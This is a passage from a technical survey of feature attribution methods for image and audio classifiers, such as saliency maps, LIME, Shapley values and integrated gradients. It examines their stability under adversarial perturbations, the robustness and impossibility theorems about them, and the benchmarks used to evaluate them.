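| DenseNet161 | 37.8 | 19.4 | 22.8 | 28.1 | 29.0 |
| Inception v3 | 40.9 | 27.9 | 26.5 | 35.4 | 36.7 |

LIME leads saliency by 11 to 18 percentage points here. When Hoedt and colleagues used 16 equal squares instead, the lead shrank to 2 points or less on every network, and saliency was slightly ahead on AlexNet. Segment size is a likely explanation. In a weighted-sum classifier, when an attack changes every value by the same amount, each segment contributes to the attack's effect in proportion to its *total* absolute gradient. The average absolute gradient ranks equal squares correctly but underrates large superpixels. LIME measures the effect of hiding the whole superpixel, so its scores account for size.

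Averaging over noisy images helped saliency on four of the five networks, by 3 to 10 points. This is modest evidence that nearby contexts carry useful information about an attack. But the effect depends on the method, since the same averaging lowered the label-flip rate of guided backpropagation on all five networks.

VarGrad did about as well as SmoothGrad, although it measures something different. It is high for pixels whose derivatives change when noise is added to the image, so it partly measures context dependence. It would be zero everywhere if all the noisy images stayed within a single linear region of a ReLU network.

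On images, the four unsmoothed methods did at least as well as the baseline, which ranks by perturbation size. They were slightly better on AlexNet and Inception v3, while on DenseNet only LIME was better. But on a network that detects singing in short excerpts of music, LIME did worse than the baseline for almost any number of segments. Its top three segments changed the answer from "singing" to "no singing" in 32 per cent of cases, and the other way in 41 per cent.

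The difference between the two attacks probably explains much of this contrast. On images, Hoedt and colleagues used an attack that follows the sign of the gradient and changes most values by similar amounts, so the size of the change in a segment is a poor guide to whether that segment matters. Their attack on sound also minimised the perturbation's total size, which tends to concentrate the change where the network is most sensitive. The size of the change in each segment of sound therefore carries information that the attacker obtained from the network's gradients.

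Hoedt and colleagues conclude that the methods often fail to identify the most relevant parts of an input. The label-flip rates alone cannot establish this, because an attack may need more than three segments to succeed. With 16 squares there are 560 groups of three, so testing them all on each image would give the highest rate any method could reach. A separate test avoids this problem by using only attacks that still succeed when reduced to one, three or five segments. When only one segment was altered, every method missed it in most of the images for Inception v3, and LIME also missed it in more than half of the sound excerpts.

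### How the map shifts when the class changes

A map could also reveal an attack by looking unusual, even if it does not show where the attack changed the image. The evidence on how much attacks change maps is inconsistent.

*Saliency Methods for Explaining Adversarial Attacks* (2019) compared maps of clean and attacked ImageNet photographs for the network VGG16, using three kinds of attack. For every established method tested, the map for the predicted class looked the same before and after the attack. The paper counts this as a failure of those methods, since the attacks had changed the network's prediction. Only the paper's own variant of guided backpropagation gave visibly different maps.

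In *Deep neural network loses attention to adversarial images*, Kotyan and Vargas (2021) found that two attacks clearly shifted the guided backpropagation maps of a ResNet trained on CIFAR-10. One attack changes a few pixels strongly, and the other follows the gradient to change all pixels slightly. After the first attack, the map for the predicted class moved towards the changed pixels or away from them. After the second, it spread out around the object. Kotyan and Vargas judged these shifts by eye from a few examples, so it is hard to say how common they are.

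Image size may explain some of the disagreement. A CIFAR-10 image has only 1,024 pixels, so one altered pixel is easy to see in its map, while a faint change spread over a large photograph does not show up in any one place.

The choice of class also matters when comparing maps. If an attack makes a classifier label a ship as a cat, comparing the clean image's ship map with the attacked image's cat map changes both the class and the image. Kotyan and Vargas also compared maps for a fixed class. In the few-pixel attack, the map for the true class hardly changed, and most of the change was in the map for the wrong class. Someone looking only at the true class's map could miss the attack.

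*Input-Dependent Fisher Information for Local Sensitivity Analysis of Medical Image Classifiers* (2026) measures the correlation between the maps of the clean and the attacked image instead of comparing them visually. The paper's own map, based on how the predicted probabilities respond to small changes in the image, had the lowest correlation of the methods it compared. The paper interprets the low correlation as sensitivity to the attack and warns that it is not evidence that the map correctly identifies what the classifier uses.

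A detector based on such maps usually has no clean image for comparison, so it must compare each map with those typical of ordinary images. It also works only if harmless noise changes the map much less than an attack does, which is often not the case.

### Curvature and the movement of a map

Now suppose that the class stays the same. For a small change $\delta$ to the image, the gradient changes by

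$$\nabla S_c(x+\delta) - \nabla S_c(x) = \int_0^1 H(x+t\delta)\,\delta\, dt \approx H(x)\,\delta$$

where $H$ is the Hessian of the class score. The map therefore moves by at most the length of $\delta$ times the greatest curvature between the two images. The score itself changes by approximately $\nabla S_c(x)^\top\delta + \tfrac12\delta^\top H\delta$. This can be zero even when $H\delta$ is large.

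Two pixels are enough to show this. Let

$$S = 5 + 50\,(x_1 - 0.5)(x_2 - 0.5)$$

At $(0.51, 0.50)$ the score is 5 and the gradient is $(0, 0.5)$, so the map highlights only the second pixel. At $(0.50, 0.51)$ the score is still 5, but the gradient is $(0.5, 0)$, so the map highlights only the first. Each pixel differs by 0.01 between the two inputs, which is less than three steps on the usual scale from 0 to 255.

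With a black baseline, the Shapley values at the two points are $(-6.375, -6.125)$ and $(-6.125, -6.375)$. The two values also swap, but each changes by only 4 per cent. The gradient is easy to redirect here because it is small compared with the curvature. If the score also contained the term $10x_1 + 10x_2$, the gradient would change only from $(10, 10.5)$ to $(10.5, 10)$.

In a ReLU network, the gradient changes only at the borders where gates switch. Sarpong and Commey credit this explanation of unstable maps to Dombrowski and colleagues and add that the change in the map can be arbitrarily large. But for a fixed network, the change in the gradient is bounded. If the score never changes by more than $L$ times the distance moved, no gradient is longer than $L$, so two gradients differ by at most $2L$.

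### Measurements from 2017 to 2025

In *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017) call an interpretation fragile if one can find an image that looks the same as the original and gets the same label but has a substantially different map. They searched for such images among 512 correctly classified ImageNet photographs and in CIFAR-10, and compared the maps by rank correlation and by the overlap between their highest-scoring pixels. They rescaled each map to a fixed total so that only the relative importance of the pixels counted.

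They found that maps from the plain gradient, integrated gradients and *DeepLIFT*, which passes contributions back through the layers relative to a reference image, were all fragile. Integrated gradients also uses a reference image, so using more than the gradient at the current image did not remove the problem.

Pesce, Wei and Mengaldo (2025), in *EXIAA*, compared deliberately chosen changes to ImageNet images with Gaussian noise, using a ResNet-18 and a vision transformer. They measured the total absolute difference between the saliency maps before and after each change, as a percentage of the original map's total. Identical maps score 0. Unrelated maps have no fixed score, but two whose values followed an exponential distribution would score 100 per cent.

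The table gives results for one of the milder settings. *DeepLIFT SHAP* averages DeepLIFT over many reference images to approximate Shapley values. The last two columns give the average change in the probability of the predicted class, in percentage points.

| Network and method | Map change, chosen perturbation | Map change, noise | Probability change, chosen perturbation | Probability change, noise |
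|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, saliency | 56.4% | 45.7% | 1.47 | 0.62 |
| ResNet-18, DeepLIFT SHAP | 49.0% | 41.9% | 1.45 | 0.62 |
| Vision transformer, saliency | 57.7% | 30.3% | 0.93 | 0.29 |
| Vision transformer, DeepLIFT SHAP | 88.6% | 41.1% | 1.44 | 0.29 |

Pesce and colleagues emphasise how far their perturbations move the maps, but the figures for noise may matter more for ordinary use. On the ResNet, noise that changed the predicted probability by less than one point moved the saliency map by 46 per cent, about four fifths as far as the chosen perturbation did. At the smallest perturbation sizes, noise moved the ResNet's DeepLIFT SHAP maps slightly further than the chosen perturbation did (15.1 per cent against 11.5). A detector based on attribution maps would therefore have trouble telling an attacked image from a grainy photograph.

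The table gives little evidence that averaging over references makes a map more stable. Under noise, DeepLIFT SHAP maps changed slightly less than saliency maps on the ResNet and considerably more on the transformer. The comparison is rough because DeepLIFT SHAP keeps signs and saliency discards them, so DeepLIFT SHAP maps can differ more on this scale. DeepLIFT SHAP also only approximates Shapley values, and the exact values could behave differently.

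### What a bound on Shapley values guarantees

Lin, Covert and Lee (2023), in *On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions*, prove limits on how far such maps can move. They assume that the classifier's output changes by at most $L$ times the distance between two images, which is called *Lipschitz continuity*. For methods that replace missing pixels with a fixed baseline, the argument is short:

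1. If the image moves by $\delta$, the score $u(S)$ of every partly visible version changes by at most $L\|\delta\|$.
2. A marginal contribution is the difference between two such scores, so it changes by at most $2L\|\delta\|$.
3. The Shapley value is an average of marginal contributions, so it obeys the same limit.
4. For a map with $d$ players, the square root of the summed squared changes is at most

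$$\|\phi(x+\delta) - \phi(x)\| \le 2\sqrt{d}\; L\,\|\delta\|$$

The leave-one-out effect is also a marginal contribution, so the same bound holds for it, and averaging over contexts gives no extra protection in this theorem. Removal methods have an advantage over the gradient because they remove the pixel completely. Their guarantee requires only that the network's *output* change gradually, while a comparable guarantee for the gradient requires its *slope* to change gradually.

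For the earlier function $\mathrm{relu}(x_1 + x_2 - 1)$, moving the input from $(0.6, 0.39)$ to $(0.6, 0.41)$ raises the first pixel's derivative from 0 to 1, but raises its leave-one-out effect only from 0 to 0.01 and its Shapley value only from 0 to 0.005.

Another result in the paper does favour averaging. It shows that the change in the map is at most a multiple of the combined change in all $2^d$ scores, the square root of the sum of their squared changes. With 16 players, the multiplier is at most 4.1 for the leave-one-out effect, 0.35 for the Shapley value and 0.008 for the Banzhaf value. Averaging thus dampens changes that vary from one context to another, but it cannot dampen one that raises a patch's contribution in every context.

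Combining this result with the first step above gives a stronger bound for the Banzhaf value. Each of the $2^d$ scores changes by at most $L\|\delta\|$, so their combined change is at most $2^{d/2}L\|\delta\|$. The Banzhaf multiplier is $2^{1-d/2}$, and the product is

$$2L\,\|\delta\|$$

however many players there are. With 196 patches, this is 14 times smaller than the bound for the Shapley value. The same combination does not improve the Shapley bound, because the Shapley value puts much of its weight on a few nearly empty and nearly complete images.

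All these guarantees are weak for a network that is easy to attack. If a perturbation of length 1 can change a logit by 10, then $L$ is at least 10, and the bound for 196 patches allows a perturbation of that length to change the Shapley map by 280. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that their bounds are conservative and conclude that the stability of an attribution depends largely on the stability of the model.

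Conditional sampling adds another source of change, because a small change in the visible pixels can alter which values are plausible for the hidden ones. The factor $L$ then becomes $L + 2BM$, where $B$ is the largest possible output and $M$ limits how quickly the distribution of the hidden pixels can change. For two standardised Gaussian inputs and outputs between 0 and 1, the paper's formula gives an extra term of about 1.4 if the correlation is 0.6, and about 10 if it is 0.99. Neighbouring pixels in photographs are usually strongly correlated, so the guarantee is weaker where conditional sampling seems most natural.

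Methods that query masked images can also give misleading results if the model behaves differently on those images than on ordinary ones. Lin and colleagues prove that conditional sampling protects against this if the filled-in images are realistic.

In their experiments, Shapley values changed less when the network was trained with *weight decay*, a penalty on large weights that tends to lower $L$. This held for a wine dataset with three ways of removing features, and for MNIST with two baselines.

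### Networks with steadier maps

Adversarial training affects the gradient directly. If the attacker may change every value by up to $\epsilon$, the highest loss within reach is approximately

$$\ell(x) + \epsilon\,\|\nabla \ell(x)\|_1$$

for small $\epsilon$. The training therefore penalises the sum of the absolute derivatives of the loss. A penalty of this form tends to push many small derivatives close to zero and leave a few larger ones, which makes the maps look cleaner.

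A network's gradient can vary widely around a photograph even when its output stays nearly constant. For example, the function $5 + 0.01\sin(100x)$ stays within 0.01 of 5, but its derivative swings from 1 to −1 when $x$ changes by about 0.03.

Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi (2026), in *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*, derive a bound for a network with a single layer, $f(x) = \sigma(w^\top x)$:

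$$\|\nabla f(x') - \nabla f(x)\| \le \max|\sigma''|\;\|w\|^2\;\|x'-x\|$$

Lower curvature and smaller weights therefore give a steadier gradient. But the gradient in this model is always a multiple of $w$, so changing the image can strengthen or weaken the whole map but cannot move importance from one pixel to another. The bound does not cover the kind of instability that Ghorbani and colleagues measured, which requires a network with more than one such unit.

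The experiments used deeper networks and three datasets: Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing), CIFAR-10 and ImageNette. They compared ordinary training, adversarial training, and adversarial training with an added layer that blurs the signals inside the network. The tests covered 1,000 images per dataset that all three networks classified correctly.

Under Gaussian noise, the maps of the adversarially trained networks kept their structure better than those of ordinary networks, and blurring improved this further. Adversarial training also concentrated the saliency on fewer pixels, as measured by the *Gini index*, which is 0 for a uniform map and approaches 1 when a few pixels hold nearly all the saliency. The index rose from 0.54 to 0.74 on Fashion-MNIST and from 0.49 to 0.68 on CIFAR-10, but only from 0.51 to 0.53 on ImageNette.

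A second measure of stability, which compares how much the map changes with how much the logits change, became worse. Lower values are better, and for plain gradients it rose from 11.0 to 13.1 on Fashion-MNIST, from 2.33 to 2.55 on CIFAR-10 and from 2.74 to 2.88 on ImageNette. Blurring reversed more than half of the rise on Fashion-MNIST and ImageNette but almost none of it on CIFAR-10. Bhusal and colleagues describe the rise as a drawback of adversarial training. It could also result from how the measure is defined, since a network whose logits respond less to a given change will score worse even if its map changes no more.

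Steadier maps are not necessarily more accurate. One test, much like the one used for H-Sets, removes the highest-ranked pixels, and a higher score means that those pixels mattered more to the network. With adversarial training, the scores for plain gradients went from 0.22 to 0.21 on Fashion-MNIST and from 0.20 to 0.23 on CIFAR-10, and stayed at 0.13 on ImageNette. So on Fashion-MNIST, adversarial training made the maps much sparser but no better at identifying the pixels the network relied on. The blurred version reached 0.19 on ImageNette, which is better evidence of an improvement. But each score comes from a different network, and the networks may differ in how sensitive they are to losing any pixels, important or not.

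A program that showed the same bright disc for every photograph would pass any stability test, but its maps would be uninformative. Lin and colleagues therefore also checked whether attributions changed, as they should, when they replaced a trained network's weights with random ones, layer by layer. On the wine data, the removal-based maps diverged from the originals faster than those from integrated gradients and gradient times input.

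Adversarial training replaces the network being explained with a different one. The new network may rely more on the object itself, as the foreground components in Wang's study suggested, and a clean map would then describe it accurately. But that map would not show why the ordinary network made its decision or where that network is vulnerable.

People may also trust a tidy map too readily. Bhusal and colleagues showed 65 graduate students unlabeled maps from all three networks and asked them to rate their trust in the model's classification from 1 to 5. The average was 2.02 for ordinary training, 3.08 for adversarial training and 3.14 with blurring. On both datasets in the study, the two more trusted networks misclassified ordinary test images about twice as often as the least trusted one.

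## Whether reliance on one context is a bias

Wang and colleagues called the adversarial saliency map biased because it measures each pixel's effect in one context. Whether they are right depends on what people use the map for, since the same number can estimate one quantity poorly and measure another exactly.

### What the map is supposed to estimate

The argument for calling reliance on one context a bias is that it misleads people who read saliency maps. They usually take a bright pixel to be important to the classifier in general and a dark pixel to be irrelevant, but the gradient supports neither conclusion. For example, the eye and the beak can both be dark when either alone is enough for the classifier to confidently predict "bird". The pixel scores also don't add up to a fixed total, so they can't show what fraction of the bird score comes from the beak.

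In statistics, however, bias has a definition that includes a target. If $\hat\theta$ is an estimate of a quantity $\theta$, then

$$\text{bias} = \mathbb{E}[\hat\theta] - \theta$$

As an estimate of a patch's Shapley value, the leave-one-out effect is biased because its context is always the complete image. The bias is the weighted sum of interactions in the earlier formula, and repeating the measurement doesn't reduce it. The patch's marginal contribution in one randomly drawn order also uses a single context, but it is unbiased because its average over orders is the Shapley value.

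If the goal is to measure the effect of a tiny change to the image at hand, the gradient is exact and the Shapley value is biased. The Shapley value gives each pixel 0.5 for both the AND and OR functions, while the derivatives are 1 for AND and 0 for OR. The gradient is therefore biased as a measure of each region's share of the score, but not as a measure of the effect of a slight change to a pixel.

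### A theorem about behaviour near the image

In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) ask whether someone who sees only an attribution map can tell how a model behaves near the image. One pixel varies by up to $\delta$ in either direction while the others stay fixed. That person has to decide between two hypotheses, for example that the score rises as the pixel gets brighter, or that it falls.

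A test is any rule that takes the map and returns the probability of choosing the second hypothesis. Its *specificity* is the lowest probability of a correct answer among all models for which the first hypothesis is true. Its *sensitivity* is the same for the second hypothesis. Someone who ignores the map and tosses a coin gets 0.5 for both. Other ways of guessing trade one for the other, but the sum stays at 1. The main theorem states that, for any complete and linear attribution method,

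$$\text{specificity} + \text{sensitivity} \le 1$$

Completeness requires the attributions to sum to the model's output minus its average output over the baselines. Linearity applies only to models that are sums of separate functions, one for each pixel. It requires each pixel to get the attribution it would get if its function were the whole model. Integrated gradients and *SHAP*, the standard family of Shapley-based attributions, satisfy both conditions.

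The theorem also requires the baseline to lie at least partly outside the interval that interests the user, which rules out a nearly black pixel with a black baseline. The class of possible models must be rich enough to combine any behaviour inside the interval with simple piecewise linear behaviour outside it, as ReLU networks of reasonable size can.

Two small models show how the proof works. Each model's output depends on only one pixel, whose current value is 0.6, and the baseline is 0. The output changes linearly between the values in the table.

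| Pixel value | 0 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output of the first model | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| Output of the second model | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.4 |

Around 0.6, the first model rises and the second falls. By completeness and linearity, both models have the same attributions, $0.5 - 0.2 = 0.3$ for one pixel and 0 for every other. Because the maps are identical, a test based on them must return "falling" with the same probability $p$ for both models. Its specificity is therefore at most $1-p$ and its sensitivity at most $p$. The general proof constructs such a pair for any two local behaviours by adjusting the models outside the interval until their attributions agree. The gradient distinguishes this pair, since it is 1 for the first model and −1 for the second.

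Neither model contains any interaction between pixels, so the pixel's marginal contribution is 0.3 in every context. The leave-one-out effect, which uses only the full image, is also 0.3 for both. The failure therefore comes from the long step to the baseline, and the theorem is weak evidence about whether one context is better than many. SmoothGrad averages over many contexts but is not complete, so the theorem doesn't apply to it.

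### Where the gradient succeeds and where it fails

Bilodeau and colleagues also state a positive result for the gradient. Suppose the pixel moves by up to $\delta$. If $\delta$ is small enough, they claim, the gradient always separates models whose output changes by at most $\delta\varepsilon/2$ from models whose output changes by more than $\delta\varepsilon$.

As printed, the claim is too strong, because one value of $\delta$ has to work for every differentiable model. A model could stay flat for the first half of the interval and then rise steeply, and its gradient at the image would be zero, just like that of a constant model. The claim does hold if slopes can't change too quickly. If the second derivative never exceeds $C$ in size, the gradient gives the right answer whenever

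$$\delta \le \frac{\varepsilon}{2C}$$

In a ReLU network, it is enough that no ReLU switches on or off within the interval. The contrast with complete methods still holds after this correction, because smoothing the corners of the two models in the table makes $C$ finite for both without changing their attributions.

Over a longer step, the gradient wrongly predicts the change in output for the same two models. For the second model, the slope of −1 implies that darkening the pixel from 0.6 to 0 will raise the output by 0.6, but the output falls by 0.3, which matches the attribution.

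The theorem concerns the worst model in a large class, and a method could fail on that model while working for most others. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore consider a simple family, $f(x) = ax^n - x$, with $a$ drawn from a standard normal distribution. They calculate that a complete attribution at $x = 1$ has the opposite sign to the slope for more than a quarter of these models. That figure depends on the baseline more than their statement suggests. With $n = 2$ and a baseline that is 0.8 or −0.8 with equal probability, the signs disagree for 31 per cent of the models. With a baseline of 0.8 alone, which also meets their stated condition, they disagree for only 2 per cent.

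### Eight datasets

To test whether trained networks have the same problem, Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of eight datasets and examined 20 test examples per dataset. Five datasets were tables of data on wines, credit applications, chess positions, proteins and abalone. The other three were MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, on which the networks were 99, 90 and 80 per cent accurate.

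They set each feature to 20 values within 10 per cent of its range on either side of its original value, kept the rest of the example fixed, and computed the output each time. On images, they did this for ten random pixels. They then tested whether the attributions could predict whether raising a feature would increase the output, and whether the output was unusually sensitive to that feature. They counted the output as unusually sensitive if it varied more than in 80 per cent of a set of comparison cases. For each of the two predictions, they tried 40 thresholds and plotted correct detections against false alarms.

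SHAP and integrated gradients stayed close to guessing in almost every plot. On tabular data, the gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better. On the three image datasets, every method, including the gradient, was close to guessing. Changes of 1 to 50 per cent of the range gave similar results. The paper presents these results as curves, without summary scores.

For image classifiers, the gradient showed no advantage in the experiment. Its poor result is surprising, because moving one pixel by a tenth of its range should switch few gates in most networks. Bilodeau and colleagues suggest that the tabular models are simpler. Rounding may also have contributed, since they report that the output sometimes didn't change when they made the intervals even smaller. A saturated softmax would have this effect. The SHAP estimates for images were also coarse, because the program hid pixels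 in groups.

### Querying the model directly

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend stating the question precisely and then evaluating the model at enough altered inputs to answer it. To find out whether a pixel affects the output, a program can try $n$ random values of that pixel within a range of length $\delta$. If the output changes by at most $L$ per unit of pixel value, a bump of height $\varepsilon$ is at least $2\varepsilon/L$ wide. The program then detects it with probability

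$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{2\varepsilon}{L\delta}\right)^n$$

The test gives no false alarms, because a model that ignores the pixel returns the same output every time. With $L = 1$, a bump of 0.01 and a range of 0.05, five evaluations detect the effect with probability 0.92.

Several pixels that change together are much harder to test. For ten pixels, such as a small watermark on an X-ray, Bilodeau and colleagues estimate that a detection probability above 90 per cent requires roughly 20,000 evaluations. That count grows exponentially with the number of pixels.

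Direct querying still measures the watermark's effect in one context, since everything outside the watermark stays unchanged. Unlike the gradient, it isn't limited to tiny steps, and it doesn't use images that have other parts missing.

### A network with a known answer

Another way to judge attribution methods is to compare their maps with the pixels a network actually uses, but nobody knows exactly which those are for an ordinary trained network. Artificial images alone don't solve this. In *AttributionLab*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023) trained a network on two images, each with one shape in the centre and another near the edge. The network learned to classify both correctly. It still did so with only the edge shapes, but with only the central shapes its accuracy fell to 50 per cent, the same as guessing. A map that highlighted the centre would have matched the design of the images but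 been wrong about what the network used.

Zhang and colleagues set a network's weights by hand. Its input images contain four patches of different colours on a nearly black background, whose red, green and blue values are all 20. The network counts the pixels of each patch colour and picks the most common colour. In the correct saliency map, pixels of the winning colour get +1, pixels of the other three colours get −1, and the background gets 0. To imitate a trained network's erratic response to unfamiliar images, they added random connections that carry signals from any other colour into the counting layers.

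Each method's score combined how much of its attribution fell on relevant pixels with how many of those pixels it found, and the pass mark was 0.5. Integrated gradients failed with a black baseline and passed with the true background colour, and occlusion showed the same dependence on the baseline. The two baselines look almost the same, but an integrated gradients path that starts at black takes every background pixel through unfamiliar colours. With the true baseline, background pixels don't change along the path and so get no attribution.

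DeepSHAP (also called DeepLIFT SHAP) passed when the comparison ignored signs but failed when it treated positive and negative pixels separately. The method therefore found the relevant pixels but often got the direction of their effect wrong. The comparison included guided backpropagation but not the plain gradient.

When the colours are familiar, each pixel adds one to its colour's count whatever the other pixels are, so the logits contain no interactions between pixels. The test can therefore expose a bad baseline, but it can't show whether one context is enough. Its answer key also depends on a particular way of removing pixels, because a pixel counts as relevant if replacing it with the background colour changes the output.

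### Averaging over other images

*AGOP as Explanation* (Katakam, 2026), a short workshop paper, tests a different kind of average, the *average gradient outer product* (AGOP). The simplest version of the method averages each pixel's squared derivative over the training images, which gives one map for all images. A second version multiplies the gradient at the current image by the square root of this average, after rescaling it.

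The network has to tell whether each 8 by 8 pixel test image contains a T or an L, both made of four pixels. In one task the shape adds brightness to a noisy background, and in another it multiplies the background. The shape stays in a fixed place in these two tasks but appears at a random position and angle in a third. The score is the number of pixels shared by the highlighted area and the shape, divided by the number in at least one of them.

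| Map | Shape added | Shape multiplied | Shape moved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.059 | 0.060 | 0.061 |
| Gradient | 0.201 | 0.090 | 0.225 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.181 | 0.165 | 0.242 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.218 | 0.048 | 0.540 |
| Gradient weighted by the training average | 0.314 | 0.204 | 0.233 |
| Training average alone | 0.235 | 0.337 | 0.080 |

The last row supports both sides of the dispute. When the shape multiplies the background, the gradient averaged over training images locates the shape much better than the gradient at one image, which is noisy. But the same average is barely better than a random map when the shape moves, because it contains no information about the image being explained.

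Integrated gradients did best on moving shapes but worse than a random map on multiplied ones. Katakam attributes the poor result to noisy gradients along the path. Another possible cause is that the method multiplies each pixel's average gradient by the pixel's value, so a shape pixel close to the black baseline gets little credit. Katakam tested no method that removes pixels in different combinations, so the results provide little evidence about Shapley values in the strict sense.

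This task multiplies the shape and the background at the same pixel, and doesn't require any two pixels to interact. A fourth task did require pixels to interact, because its labels followed an exclusive-or rule. Katakam reports that every method struggled on it. However, several of the overlap scores are negative, which is impossible under the usual definition of overlap, so it is hard to tell how badly the methods did.

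The paper repeats the comparison with a ResNet-18 and rendered scenes of metal and rubber objects. Neither the weighted gradient, which scored 0.129, nor integrated gradients, which scored 0.109, found the objects better than a random map, which scored 0.130. Katakam presents the weighted gradient's score as an 18 per cent improvement over integrated gradients.

### What a mask can confirm

In a larger test of eleven networks on photographs and X-rays, Cedro and Chlebus compared maps with masks of the relevant animal or diseased area. They took as many of the highest-ranked pixels as the mask contains and calculated what fraction lay inside the mask. A random ranking would score the fraction of the image that the mask covers. The table gives the lowest and highest scores among the eleven networks.

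| Images | Chance | Gradient | Integrated gradients | GradientSHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X-rays with COVID-19 | 0.181 | 0.247–0.296 | 0.201–0.235 | 0.198–0.233 |
| Cats and dogs | 0.297 | 0.320–0.367 | 0.328–0.358 | 0.325–0.356 |
| X-rays with a collapsed lung | 0.014 | 0.014–0.033 | 0.018–0.032 | 0.016–0.031 |

On the COVID-19 X-rays, the gradient scored higher than both averaging methods for every network. On the other two sets, all three methods scored almost the same. Cedro and Chlebus also measured whether positive attributions fell inside the mask and negative ones outside it. All three methods scored within about 0.005 of 0.5 on this test, the level expected by chance.

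These scores compare a map with a doctor's or annotator's judgement, without changing the image. A network may rely on something outside the mask, so the gradient's higher scores on the COVID-19 X-rays are only weak evidence that its maps are more accurate.

### Deletion and insertion tests choose contexts too

Deletion and insertion tests avoid the doctor's judgement by measuring the network's own response. But each test measures it in a particular sequence of contexts. Let $T_k$ be the $k$ highest-ranked regions out of $n$. The average insertion score is

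$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} u(T_k) = u(\varnothing) + \sum_{k=1}^{n}\frac{n-k+1}{n}\big[u(T_k) - u(T_{k-1})\big]$$

The test measures the first region's contribution on an otherwise empty image and gives it a weight of 1, while the last region's weight is only $1/n$. A deletion test uses the same weights but starts from the complete image, so it gives the most weight to the first region's leave-one-out effect.

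The two tests can therefore rate the same ranking differently. In the version of the bird game where the eye or the beak alone is enough for a score of 0.9, the rankings "eye, beak, sky" and "eye, sky, beak" both have an average insertion score of 0.9, so the insertion test doesn't distinguish the beak from the sky. Their deletion scores are 0.3 and 0.6. Lower is better, so the ranking that puts the beak second does better on the deletion test.

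*A Good Initialization Is All You Need for Faithful Visual Attribution* (Gu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports the same kind of conflict in trained networks. Its method divides each image into 64 regions and searches for a ranking of them by measuring the class score with different regions visible, as the insertion test does. Starting the search from a better set of regions raised the insertion score on ResNet-101 from 0.841 to 0.848 but worsened the deletion score from 0.130 to 0.142. On another network, insertion rose from 0.668 to 0.685 and deletion worsened from 0.046 to 0.072.

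Zhang and colleagues used the hand-built colour counter to check such tests directly, comparing each test's ranking of eight methods with the ranking based on the correct maps. The table gives the reported rank correlations, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. *Sensitivity-N* perturbs random sets of pixels and compares the change in output with the sum of those pixels' attributions.

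| Response to unfamiliar colours | Insertion | Deletion | Sensitivity-N |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erratic | 0.02 | 0.47 | 0.65 |
| None | 0.42 | 0.61 | 0.81 |

The agreement may be even worse than in the first row. The ranks in the paper's appendix imply correlations of −0.36, −0.19 and 0.02. Integrated gradients ranked first in both the insertion and deletion tests but seventh of eight when measured against the correct maps. A likely reason is that the tests painted removed pixels black and the method used a black baseline, so both included the same unfamiliar colours.

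The workshop paper on AGOP reports a similar mismatch. In the task with multiplied shapes, integrated gradients had a deletion score of 0.460 and the gradient had 0.462, although only the gradient located the shape better than chance. In the rendered scenes, the gradient, integrated gradients and a random map all had a deletion score of 0.479.

Gupta and colleagues propose tying the insertion test more closely to the original image. For one photograph, their classifier gave "desk" a probability of 0.67 and "desktop computer" 0.13. An ordinary insertion test gives a map a higher score the more it raises the probability of the chosen class. Their test also penalises a "desktop computer" map if its average insertion score is far above 0.13, because the map would justify an answer to which the classifier gave a low probability. This makes misleading masks easier to detect, though the test still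 measures the network's response to partly grey images.

### Matching the measurement to the question

None of these tests can determine the best attribution method for all purposes, because each one either fixes a step and a set of contexts or does not use the network's response. Choosing a method is easier when the analyst has a specific question about the classifier. The table lists four such questions, a measurement that answers each, and what the analyst should check or report with that measurement.

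| Question | Fitting measurement | Values of the other pixels | What to check or report |
|---|---|---|---|
| What would a tiny change to this pixel do now? | Gradient, with its sign | As in the image | Which class output it describes, and whether the prediction holds for the intended change |
| What would removing this region do now? | Score before and after replacing the region | As in the image | The replacement, and whether another region could do the same job |
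| What share of the whole score belongs to each region? | Shapley values, or integrated gradients if faded images are a meaningful comparison | Present and missing in every combination, or faded together | The baseline, and the interactions between regions |
| What share of an attack's effect belongs to each changed pixel? | Shapley values with the original image as the baseline | Original or altered, in every combination | Which logits define success, and how accurate the estimate is |
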